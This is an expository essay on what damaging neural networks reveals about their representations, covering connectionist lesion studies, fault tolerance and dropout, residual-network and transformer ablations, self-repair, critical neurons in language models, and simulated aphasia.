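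Davies (2010) defends cognitive neuropsychology by denying that it relies on a special rule for inferring modules from double dissociations. If he is right, proving the rule invalid does not discredit the field. Researchers can still ask which theory best explains a pattern of deficits, just as they can for smooth curves. Connectionist models made that question harder by adding explanations that few had considered, which researchers must now compare with the modular one.

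### How to damage a network

Modellers also had to decide what should count as a lesion. Small (1991) complained in *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models* that modellers took great care to make their networks anatomically plausible, then damaged them in ways that no disease does. A stroke usually destroys one region of the brain (a *focal* lesion), while Alzheimer's disease damages many separate cells over a wide area (a *diffuse* lesion).

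Acquired dyslexia typically follows focal damage, but Hinton and Shallice often scattered their damage by deleting random connections or adding noise to all the weights. Small argued that removing some of the intermediate units would count as focal damage only if those units lay next to each other. Most networks of the time had no spatial layout, so the idea of adjacent units did not apply to them.

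Small suggested that focal and diffuse damage might cause deficits for different reasons. A focal lesion can remove the computation that a region performs. Diffuse damage may impair thought without any one local loss being responsible, because the brain as a whole is a distributed device. If he was right, deleting random units tests how a network responds to something like Alzheimer's disease, and a gradual decline in performance doesn't predict how it would respond to something like a stroke.

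*Patterns of Functional Damage in Neural Network Models of Associative Memory* analyses focal lesions in a memory model whose units have positions in space. It predicts that several small lesions do more harm than one large lesion of the same total size. This may be because the small lesions have more edge in total, so more of the surviving units lose neighbours that they depend on. Four equal round holes, for example, have twice the total edge of one round hole with the same total area.

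Damage to both sides of the brain often severely impairs people and animals, while damage to one side may have little or no effect, even when the lesions are equally large. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found the same difference in a distributed network with attractors and in simple networks without feedback.

Plain redundancy would have a similar effect. Suppose a store keeps one copy of each item on each side. Destroying one whole side loses no items, but destroying a random half of each side, which removes just as much of the store, loses a quarter of them on average. So neither graceful degradation nor the harm done by damage to both sides is specific to distributed networks.

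Modellers had damaged networks by removing units, cutting connections, scaling down weights, and adding noise to weights or to the activity of units, and they often assumed that the choice of method made no difference. In 2020 Olivia Guest, Andrea Caso and Richard Cooper tested this assumption by applying different kinds of damage to two influential models, one of knowledge about objects and one of everyday sequences of actions. They found that the kind of damage could change which deficits appeared, particularly when the training items fell into groups with different statistical properties.

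They also found that these differences depended on fairly subtle details of what the models had learned. This makes it risky to match a kind of simulated damage to a disease based on similar errors, since a small change in the training set might remove the similarity. In a one-pass memory for unrelated patterns, a single formula converts one kind of damage into an equivalent amount of another, but there may be no such formula for trained networks whose items differ in frequency and similarity.

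## Does distribution by itself make a trained network tolerate damage?

Around 1990, many engineers hoped to build neural networks directly into electronic hardware, and connectionism seemed to offer a way to build machines that would keep working when parts failed. In *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, Segee (1992) quoted a typical claim from the year before, that neural networks are "extremely fault tolerant" because their knowledge is distributed. He then showed that losing a single weight could make a trained network useless. Bolt (1992) asked in the subtitle of *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks* whether neural networks are inherently fault tolerant.

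### A distributed code with no slack

Three units that can each be on or off have eight possible patterns, enough to represent eight items in a fully distributed code. But if one unit stays off permanently, only four patterns remain and each stands for two items, so no item can be identified with certainty. A local scheme with eight units, one for each item, would lose only one item if a unit failed.

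Networks do learn such codes. In the *encoder* task, one of several input units turns on, and the network must turn on the matching output unit after passing the information through a hidden layer. Judd and Munro note in *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* that when the hidden layer is small, networks use every available pattern, which works only if the hidden units are completely reliable.

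A larger hidden layer allows the patterns to be further apart. If every two patterns differ at *d* or more units, choosing the nearest stored pattern still gives the right item after up to (*d* − 1)/2 units have flipped. The three-unit code has *d* = 1 and tolerates no flips, while a code with *d* = 11 tolerates five. But Judd and Munro found that ordinary training did not spread the patterns out as well as it could have, even with 30 hidden units for 16 items.

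### Critical weights

In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, Segee and Carter (1991) trained networks to compute a sine wave. Each network had one input and one output, and trained on 50 points on the curve 30,000 times. They used *backpropagation*, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Then they set each weight to zero in turn and measured the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that counts large errors more heavily.

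In one network with 180 weights, losing any one of several weights raised the error by at least 0.707. The damaged network then performed worse than a device that ignored its input and always answered zero, which would have an error of 0.707.

Segee and Carter also trained an initially identical network while removing its least useful unit after every 500 passes. The pruned network finished with 62 weights and was about as fault tolerant as the full network. Its weights corresponded almost one to one with the full network's important weights. The full network's other 118 weights were too small to matter and could not compensate when an important weight failed. Spare capacity protects a Hopfield network without any special effort, but backpropagation had left these spare weights unused. Backpropagation reduces the error of the undamaged network, so it does not favor solutions that would also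 survive damage.

Idle weights can nevertheless make a network look more tolerant of damage. Suppose a network has five critical weights and an experimenter removes ten weights at random. The lesion misses all five about 75% of the time if the network has 180 weights, but only 40% of the time if it has 62. Segee therefore preferred to measure the worst case. In his dissertation he removed the weight whose loss did the most harm, then the one whose loss did the most harm among those left, and so on. After a few removals, a network with 100 hidden units could have an error about 20 times the size of the sine wave it was supposed to produce.

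An error that large can arise when units make large contributions that cancel. If one unit adds 10 to the output and another subtracts 9, their combined effect is only 1. But because the output depends on both units, losing either one changes it by 9 or 10.

Segee compared this network with one made of *Gaussian units*, which respond most strongly to one input value, their centre, and less to values further away. He spaced 100 of them evenly along the input range. This network tolerated damage much better, and however many weights he removed, its error never exceeded the error from having no network at all.

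When he made the units four times as wide, the network became about as intolerant of damage as the first one, even though wider units make the representation more distributed. An input in the middle of the range activates about 25 of the 100 narrow units to at least a tenth of their maximum, but it activates all 100 of the wide ones to that level.

Segee's explanation was that wide units are too smooth for the job. Adding up many broad bumps tends to blur the sine wave away, so the weights have to be large to produce it. In an endless row of evenly spaced units, the largest weight needed is

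w = s e^(σ²/4) / (σ√π),

where *s* is the spacing between the units and *σ* is their width. With Segee's spacing of about 0.12, this gives 0.09 for *σ* = 1 and 0.93 for *σ* = 4. A lost unit leaves an error as high as its weight, so losing the worst narrow unit leaves a small dent in a sine wave of height 1, while losing the worst wide unit leaves an error nearly as high as the wave itself.

Spreading the work can also make a network more tolerant of one kind of fault and less tolerant of another. Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989), in *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, studied a network in which each input activates a fixed number of weights. Increasing the network's generalisation, which means activating more weights for each input, made it less sensitive to the loss of a weight but more sensitive to a weight stuck at an extreme value. This is presumably because each weight then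 contributes less to any one answer but affects more answers. Clay and Séquin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, found that hidden units in other networks could fail in ways that did much more harm than their output going to zero.

These experiments used small networks, and a sine wave is a demanding test because every error in the output counts. A classifier only has to keep the right output above the others. Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, found some graceful degradation in a pattern-recognition task. But *Fault-tolerance characteristics of neural networks* shows that networks that compute the same function can differ significantly in how reliably they survive hardware failures.

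### Training with random faults

In 1990 Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay proposed making networks tolerant of damage by damaging them during training. For each training example, the procedure disables a few hidden units chosen at random, corrects the weights of the others, and switches the disabled units back on. If the network depends heavily on one unit, it makes a large error whenever that unit is off, and the correction adjusts the other units' weights to compensate.

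We can calculate what this procedure rewards. Suppose each unit fails independently with probability *p*, unit *i* adds *a*ᵢ to the output when it works, and the right output is *y*. The average squared error is

(y − (1 − p) Σ aᵢ)² + p(1 − p) Σ aᵢ².

The first term is small when the output is right on average. The second penalizes concentrating the output in a few units. One unit that contributes 10 adds 100*p*(1 − *p*) to the error, while ten units that contribute 1 each add only 10*p*(1 − *p*). Training therefore favours spreading the same total over more units.

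Segee tried the method with 1, 5, 10 and 20 of his 100 units disabled at a time during training. In the original kind of network, disabling 20 reduced the harm from losing the weight whose loss did the most damage at least tenfold. But accuracy fell noticeably, even when only one unit was disabled at a time.

Training with disabled units had smaller drawbacks and larger benefits for the Gaussian network. After training with 20 units disabled, it could lose nearly a tenth of its weights with essentially no effect, even when the weights whose removal did the most harm were removed first. Removing some of its larger weights made it more accurate. The first term of the formula suggests that this is because the other units learn to make up for the fifth that are missing throughout training, so the complete network overshoots by up to 25%.

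Judd and Munro tested the method on the encoder task, using hidden units that sometimes misfired, sending the opposite of their proper signal. They trained four networks with eight inputs, 30 hidden units and eight outputs, at misfiring rates of 0, 5, 10 and 30%. Networks trained at higher rates tolerated misfiring better afterwards. In a larger set of networks, the distances between hidden patterns also grew with the misfiring rate. Murray and Edwards reported that adding noise to the weights during training also improved fault tolerance.

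These methods don't necessarily work by making representations more distributed, because the penalty in the formula doesn't distinguish between ten units that each do something different and ten copies of one unit. In another of Judd and Munro's experiments, the network learned to make copies. It had to represent four items with six unreliable units, arranged in two groups of three, and at most one unit in each group misfired at a time. After training, each group stored a single bit three times, so the four items had the patterns 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111.

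*Dropout*, which Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues described in 2014, is close to the same procedure. It switches off a random share of a network's units at each step of training, and usually rescales the outputs so that they aren't too large when all the units are active. Its purpose, however, is to prevent *overfitting*, in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Segee noted earlier findings that fault-tolerant networks often generalise better, so the two aims had been linked from the start.

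### Spare copies in a symbol system

If training can produce tolerance to damage by making copies, a system with no distributed representations could become tolerant in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made this point in 1988, when they attacked connectionism and defended the *classical* view that thinking applies rules to structured symbols, much as a computer program does. They argued that resistance to damage depends on how a brain or machine implements the symbols. A classical system could survive damage too if it spread the contents of each memory register over many physical places.

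Engineers already had a method of this kind, which was to run several identical subsystems side by side and take the majority answer. With five subsystems, two can fail without effect, but a third failure can stop the whole system. Such a system tolerates damage without distributed representation, but it doesn't degrade gracefully. If each memory had its own five subsystems, though, average performance across many memories would still decline smoothly.

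Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford replied for the connectionists in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990). They argued that spreading symbols over physical space leaves out what makes distributed representations tolerate damage, which is that similar items have similar patterns. A damaged connectionist network therefore tends to settle on a related item, such as *apricot* in place of another fruit. If the patterns bear no relation to meaning, they argued, even partial damage causes a catastrophic loss.

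This reply is right about the kind of error damage causes but wrong about how much damage it takes. Suppose two patterns of 30 units represent unrelated items and differ at 15 units, while two others represent similar items and differ at only four. If damage flips each unit with 20% probability and the network picks the nearer of the two patterns, it confuses the unrelated items about 0.4% of the time and the similar ones about 10% of the time. Arbitrary patterns tolerate more damage than meaningful ones because they are further apart, but errors between meaningful patterns are more sensible because they confuse similar items. The one-pass memory for random patterns also degraded gracefully, even though its patterns had no relation to meaning.

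Chater and Oaksford's other argument is harder to answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that psychology can explain thought without referring to its implementation. But how people perform after brain damage, and which mistakes they make, are psychological facts. If the classical explanation of those facts depends on how the brain stores its symbols, then implementation matters to psychology. Evidence from damage therefore can't be ignored on the grounds that it only concerns implementation, though this argument doesn't show that the brain uses distributed representations.

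They added that if classical systems could easily have all of connectionism's attractive properties, programmers would already be using such systems. That argument may be fair for the whole list, which also includes speed and tolerance of bad input, but it is weak for damage tolerance alone, because majority voting was already in use. Berkeley (1997), in *Some Myths of Connectionism*, objected to this kind of argument because someone might still build a classical system with a property that existing ones lack.

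The computer scientist Jerome Feldman had considered the same issue for the brain in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986). He began with the popular argument that the brain can't use one neuron per concept, because about 100,000 neurons die each day and we would keep losing concepts at random. He answered it by giving each concept three or five neurons, some distance apart.

If the brain has 100 billion neurons, as he estimated, about 2.6% of them would die over 70 years. If the deaths are random and independent, this is roughly how many concepts a person would lose under each arrangement.

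| Neurons per concept | Share of concepts lost in 70 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 3 | About 1 in 60,000 |
| 5 | About 1 in 90 million |

The brain's tolerance of everyday neuron death is therefore almost no evidence for distributed representation. Three copies help against a stroke only if they are far enough apart that it doesn't destroy them all.

Feldman still rejected a dedicated neuron for every concept, but his reason was that there aren't enough neurons to have one for your grandmother at every age, in every outfit and in every position. A group of 100 on-off units, by contrast, has about 10³⁰ possible patterns. He favoured compact codes, in which a small group of units represents each concept, and rejected the opposite extreme, in which every unit helps to encode every concept. He complained that people used the term "distributed representation" even for a concept coded by two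 units.

### Networks that memorise

Deep learning researchers later linked damage tolerance to another property, how well a network generalises. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained some image classifiers on correctly labelled pictures and others on pictures whose labels they had partly or wholly shuffled. A network can get shuffled labels right only by memorising them, because they have no real connection to the pictures. Before ablation, nearly all the networks classified their training pictures almost perfectly.

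Morcos and colleagues then ablated more and more units in random order, setting their output to zero, and measured accuracy on the training pictures. They used three kinds of network, from a small one for handwritten digits to a 50-layer one for photographs. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although those trained with more shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those trained with fewer. Adding random noise to the units gave a similar result.

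They attributed this to how much of the network each task uses. Memorising unrelated labels takes more capacity than learning a general pattern, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be necessary. Similarly, a Hopfield network tolerates less damage when it stores more patterns.

The memorising networks' greater fragility is hard to attribute to local storage. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network had 2,816 feature maps (the outputs of its learned image filters) and was trained on 50,000 pictures. There were too few maps for each picture to have its own, so the memorised labels must have shared units, as in superposed storage.

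To test whether the effect depended on shuffled labels, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. The networks differed in their starting weights, the order of the training pictures, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. The five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks trained with different settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new pictures. When they drew 48 settings at random and used this area to choose one, their choice was among the best five 83% of the time.

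Morcos and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, switching off 10, 20 or 30% of the units at a time. All the networks tolerated ablation up to about the percentage used in training. Beyond it, those trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those trained on correct labels remained much more robust. They suggested that a memorising network can make just enough copies of its information to survive the dropout used in training. A network may therefore degrade smoothly up to 20% ablation only because it was trained with 20% dropout.

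Some units responded mainly to one class of picture, as we would expect from a local representation, but ablating them did no more harm than ablating other units. In the CIFAR-10 networks, ablating the more selective feature maps tended to do less harm (a correlation of −0.43).

Later researchers used the area under the ablation curve as a sign of generalisation. *AL2* (2020) applied it to a new training method and found that it mostly agreed with other measures of generalisation. But for part of training, the area was larger for networks trained with the new method, even though networks trained without it performed about equally well. The area therefore depends on more than a network's current performance.

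The ranking can also reverse when the ablations are not random. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) confirmed that networks without forced memorisation withstood random ablation better. It then used standard statistical methods to find the *directions*, or combinations of unit activities, that accounted for most of the activity in a layer. Ablating those directions did the most harm to the networks that had not memorised.

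Both results make sense if generalising networks rely on a few important directions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, but all the useful information lies along ten directions, each combining many units. Removing 100 random directions reduces the variance along each useful one by about a tenth, so the network keeps all the useful information in a weakened form. Removing the ten useful directions destroys all of that information, even though they make up only 1% of the layer's dimensions.

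## What happens when parts of residual networks and transformers are removed?

Before anyone applied it to language models, researchers in image recognition had already inferred a collection of separate parts from a smooth ablation curve. They were studying *residual networks*, introduced in 2015, in which each block of layers adds something to its input instead of replacing it. If *y*₀ is the input to the first block and *f*₁ is the function the block computes, its output is

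y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀).

A *skip connection* carries *y*₀ past the block unchanged. In a transformer, the same kind of connection carries the residual stream.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from a trained residual network and left the skip connections in place. For comparison, they also deleted layers from a trained 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. Both networks sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into ten classes. Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting any one of the residual network's 54 blocks made no noticeable difference, except for the few that shrink the picture.

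The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks at random or swapped more pairs of blocks. With 10 blocks deleted, the error was about 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network of this size, and with 20 deleted, performance dropped severely. An *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several models, also gets worse gradually as it loses members. The researchers concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of many shallow networks.

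### Eight paths through three blocks

In a network with three blocks, for example, a signal can either go through each block or take the skip connection around it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output.

| Blocks on the path | Paths in the intact network | Paths left after deleting block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Straight through | Straight through |
| One | 1; 2; 3 | 1; 3 |
| Two | 1→2; 1→3; 2→3 | 1→3 |
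| Three | 1→2→3 | – |

Each block in a residual network doubles the number of paths through it, so a network with 54 blocks has about 18 quadrillion paths. Deleting a block removes half of them and leaves the other half working. The VGG network has only one path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves one path in 1,024, or about 18 trillion. If the paths were interchangeable voters, 18 trillion of them would do as well as 18 quadrillion, and the error would not have more than tripled. Veit and colleagues' answer is that only fairly short paths matter. They found that almost all of the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. When an experimenter deletes *d* of *n* blocks, the share of paths of length *x* that survives is

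C(n − d, x) / C(n, x),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* blocks from *n*. With 10 blocks gone, 34% of the paths of length 5 survive, but only 1.5% of those of length 17. With 20 gone, even the paths of length 5 are down to 9%.

The formula counts paths, but it doesn't show that they work independently. If every block were linear, the network's output would be an exact sum of eight terms, one for each path. Real blocks are not linear, and block 3 receives the sum of everything before it, so its response to one path can depend on the others. If block 3 responds only when blocks 1 and 2 have both added something, deleting either of them also stops block 3 from responding, although the diagram still shows four intact paths.

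Every residual network with 54 blocks has 18 quadrillion paths, even before training. The evidence that these paths are independent is therefore the smooth curve, which other kinds of network could also produce.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016) offers a different kind of support. It describes a network only 14 layers deep, with ten functions side by side in each block, that had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10. Two versions of a 110-layer residual network with the same number of weights had error rates of 6.61% and 6.37%. So a shallow, wide network can match a deep one on this task, but the deep one might still compute its answers differently.

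### Refining one estimate

Deleting a block changes the input of every later block. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) pointed out that the ensemble account doesn't explain how those later blocks can still work. They proposed that neighbouring blocks work on the same features, with the first block making a rough estimate of each feature and the following blocks improving it.

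Suppose the right value of some feature is 10. The first block estimates 6, and each later block closes half of the remaining gap.

| | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Block 2 deleted | 6 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Deleting any one of the last three blocks gives a final value of 9 instead of 9.5. Deleting two gives 8, and deleting all three gives 6. The decline is gradual, and swapping these blocks makes no difference. These blocks therefore reproduce both of Veit and colleagues' results, even though they work in sequence on a single estimate rather than voting.

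This account also explains why some deletions do more harm than others. Residual networks for images consist of a few *stages*, and the size of the representation changes between them. Greff and colleagues expected blocks to be roughly interchangeable within a stage but not between stages, and Veit and colleagues found that deleting the blocks that change the representation's size did the most harm.

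Greff and colleagues also tested whether the estimates are right on average, as their theory requires. They ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer residual network and measured how far each block's output was from the value its stage was approaching. The average error stayed close to zero in three of the four stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the values.

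The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks. The error was probably measured against the stage's final output, in which case some shrinkage is automatic. Even someone taking random steps tends to get closer to their endpoint, because fewer steps remain.

A better test of the two accounts is whether the surviving blocks change what they do. In an ensemble of independent members, removing one does not change the outputs of the others. In the refinement example, block 2 normally adds 2. When it is missing, block 3 adds 2 instead of 1 and block 4 adds 1 instead of 0.5, which makes up for three quarters of the loss, so the final value falls by only 0.5.

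### Removing heads and layers from transformers

Early experiments on transformers found similar tolerance. In 2019 Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig removed attention heads from a translation model. Of the 96 heads in the part that reads the source sentence, only eight made a significant difference to translation quality when removed alone, and in four of those cases quality improved. Removing many heads together did more damage. When they removed heads from the whole model, starting with the least important, quality held up until about 20% were gone and then dropped sharply.

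In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed runs of neighbouring layers from several open models. One of the largest, Llama 2 70B, could lose nearly half its layers with little effect on its answers to multiple-choice questions. Removing more layers made its accuracy drop abruptly to chance. But when the researchers briefly retrained the shortened models and measured how well they predicted ordinary text, performance declined gradually, with no jump at the same point.

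The choice of score can explain part of this difference. A model can lose most of its preference for the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still be marked correct, but a score based on the probability of each word gets worse with any drop in that probability.

In the same year, Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted single layers of language models or swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, although deleting the first layer was far more harmful. The researchers suggested that middle layers build up features, later ones combine many components' votes for the next token, and the last ones sharpen the prediction. If they are right, refinement and voting both happen in the same model.

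More recent work has confirmed that models tolerate the removal of parts, but has not settled why. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that most attention heads can be removed with little loss in performance, and that large models can also do without many of their attention layers.

### Self-repair

A transformer can tolerate the loss of a part because later parts change their output to compensate. This *self-repair* happens within the same forward pass (a single run of the model from input to output), so it doesn't depend on practice, as a rat's relearning of a maze does.

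In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they ablated those heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying.

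In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. Later attention layers often compensated for part of the loss. The researchers called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. They had trained the model without dropout, so training with units missing could not explain the effect.

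In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measured self-repair more widely by ablating single heads in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text. They began with a head's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the correct token's score. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the score by exactly this amount, but the score often fell by less. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes exceeded the direct effect.

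Part of the repair happens because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before turning it into a prediction. Suppose one head's output has length 5 and everything else in the stream has length 12, at right angles to it, so the whole stream has length 13. The head adds 2 points to the right token's score and everything else adds 4. When we ablate the head, the model stretches the remaining vector from 12 back to 13, and its 4 points become 4.33. The score falls by 1.67 instead of 2, so the rescaling repairs 17% of the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that it could repair up to about 30% in real models.

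Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally lower the right token's score. If a head adds 2 points and some neurons respond to it by subtracting 1, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1. Rushing and Nanda traced this kind of repair to small sets of neurons.

Self-repair flattens an ablation curve, but the flatter curve doesn't show how the model stores information. The rescaling that contributes to self-repair happens whether a fact depends on one head or a thousand. In GPT-2 small, particular heads did the copying and others served as backups, which is redundancy. If a model has one main head and two backups, and any of them can do the whole job, performance stays the same until all three are removed, and then the model can't do the job at all.

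Self-repair by itself also does not favour refinement over voting. Layers that refine an estimate would produce self-repair, but rescaling would also produce some of it in a model whose parts all voted independently.

### A few neurons whose loss is fatal

Some small ablations do enormous harm. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons that could ruin each of 21 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked its neurons by how much their activity changed. Then they set the neurons' activity to zero, working down from the top of the list, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

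*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives some of the results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.4 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
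| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

All 21 models had such a set, with 3 to 45 neurons. The damage varied enormously. Qin and colleagues' abstract links a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a model with 72 billion weights, but that rise occurred in the much smaller Gemma-7B. The Qwen model with 72 billion weights became about 2,200 times worse, which still reduced its score to zero on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

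The damaged Llama model did worse than random guessing. Guessing evenly among its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The model's perplexity was nearly 4 million, which means it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Farah and McClelland's network had a milder form of this problem when a few distorted connections survived a lesion.

By contrast, masking up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually in three models with 70 to 72 billion weights. Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in the Qwen model, so the chance that 1,000 random ones would include its three critical neurons is less than one in a quadrillion. Even masking a random 10% of its neurons would include all three only once in 1,000 attempts. An experimenter using random ablation would probably never discover these three neurons.

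Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical neurons in each of two smaller models, and the collapse in Llama-3.2-1B was abrupt.

| Critical neurons masked | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

This is a large departure from *additivity*, where the effect of removing several parts together equals the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Language models are trained to reduce the logarithm of perplexity, so it is natural to add the effects on that scale. Adding the four separate effects this way would give a perplexity of 19.6.

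Redundancy fits the table better than the tightly coupled circuit that Qin and colleagues suggest, in which each of the four neurons depends on the others. Losing one neuron from such a circuit should do serious harm, yet any one of the four seems able to keep the model working without the other three. Qin and colleagues also suggest that the remaining neurons compensate for a masked one, which would be self-repair, but they didn't measure whether those neurons changed their output.

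Most of the critical neurons were where an MLP layer passes its result back to the residual stream. In other parts of the MLP layers, masking even the 1,000 most sensitive neurons did much less harm. Qin and colleagues describe the resulting increases in perplexity as tenfold at most, although their figures include a rise from 13 to 498 in Llama-3.2-3B. Masking that model's four critical neurons raised its perplexity to more than 386,000.

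Mengxia Yu and colleagues had already traced a similar collapse to single weights. In 2024 they reported that setting one weight to zero in a Llama model with 7 billion weights increased its perplexity about a thousandfold and made its answers no better than guesses. Removing some 7,000 other unusually large weights did little harm. The critical weight produced a very large value in the residual stream, which later layers seemed to need.

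The failure of a model after these neurons or weights are removed shows that it needs them, but not that it stores its knowledge in them. If each lamp in a street has its own wire but they all share a fuse, blowing the fuse darkens the whole street, and the blackout is no evidence of how the lamps are wired beyond the fuse. Similarly, a language model could depend on a few critical neurons whether the rest of it used distributed representations, separate heuristics or a world model.

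### Random and targeted ablation

Targeted ablation can also show which parts a particular ability depends on. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. They tested each phenomenon with 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted a model as correct when it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

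The researchers used half the sentence pairs to find the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activity differed most between the two kinds of sentence. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half of the pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% when they ablated a random 1% of units. Setting the units to their average values instead of zero gave the same pattern.

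The averages again hide large differences between models. Targeted ablation reduced performance by 20.91% in Gemma and 12.72% in Mistral, but by only 0.76% in DeepSeek. Someone who tested only DeepSeek might have concluded that no small group of units mattered for grammar.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the units that different phenomena used, which is closer to the connectionists' original question because it tests directly whether items share elements. Agreement between subject and verb ("the dogs bark"), between determiner and noun ("these dogs") and between a reflexive pronoun and its noun ("the girl saw herself") used overlapping units. On average, 15 to 23% of the top units for one type of agreement were also top units for another type, compared with 6 to 8% for phenomena that didn't involve agreement. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, although one in Gemma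 was for 52.

So these units are partly shared. A curve of average accuracy under random ablation would not have shown this, however smooth it was.

### Language models with artificial aphasia

Several groups have recently returned to the connectionists' project of damaging a network to imitate a patient. They study *aphasia*, a loss of language after brain damage, but use general language models not designed for the purpose.

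Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, showed pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that describes images in words. They started with 175 pictures from a standard clinical test and kept the 158 that the intact model named correctly. For each lesion they chose one of the model's 40 language layers, selected 10 to 100% of the 5,120 units in that layer, and multiplied each of those units' weights by 1 + *ε*, where *ε* is random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2. This gave 4,000 kinds of lesion, and they repeated each with 50 random choices of units and noise.

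Correct answers fell from 96.5% after the mildest damage to 0.6% after the most severe. Yang and colleagues call this decline graded rather than abrupt, but each point on the curve averages lesions to 40 different layers. Averaged over all levels of damage, the model named 20.2% of the pictures correctly after lesions to the first layer and 71.9% after lesions to the last. Damage to the first ten layers caused a rapid collapse, while damage to the last ten made the model drift from correct answers to related words and then to nonsense words. The smooth average could therefore come from layers that each fail at a different level of damage, just as the rats may have had different breaking points.

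Yang and colleagues then compared the model's mistakes with those of 278 patients. They sorted the responses into seven categories, such as correct answers, related words and nonsense words. For 97.8% of the patients, some lesion to the model produced results close to the patient's in at least six of the seven categories.

This figure is high partly because they could choose the best of 200,000 damaged models for each patient. It fell to 55.8% when they took the median result over the 50 repetitions of each lesion. The model also rarely replaced a word with a similar-sounding real word, such as "pair" for *pear*, although this was the main error of about a quarter of the patients.

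In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared targeted and random lesions in two related models. OLMo has ordinary MLP layers. OLMoE divides each of its 16 MLP layers into 64 small networks called *experts*, only eight of which process any given token. To choose targets, the researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but makes little sense. They ranked the units by how much each unit contributed to this training, then damaged the top 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2% in the original models.

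Scores on a text version of a clinical test fell steadily as random or targeted lesions grew, but targeted lesions did more harm at every size. The largest lesion in OLMoE covered only about 20 of its 1,024 experts, and random lesions of that size left performance fairly high. The curves for the two kinds of aphasia soon converged in OLMo but moved apart in OLMoE, so Wang and colleagues concluded that OLMo's language abilities are more distributed. Comparing the two targeted curves supports this conclusion better than the smoothness of either one does, because all the curves declined gradually.

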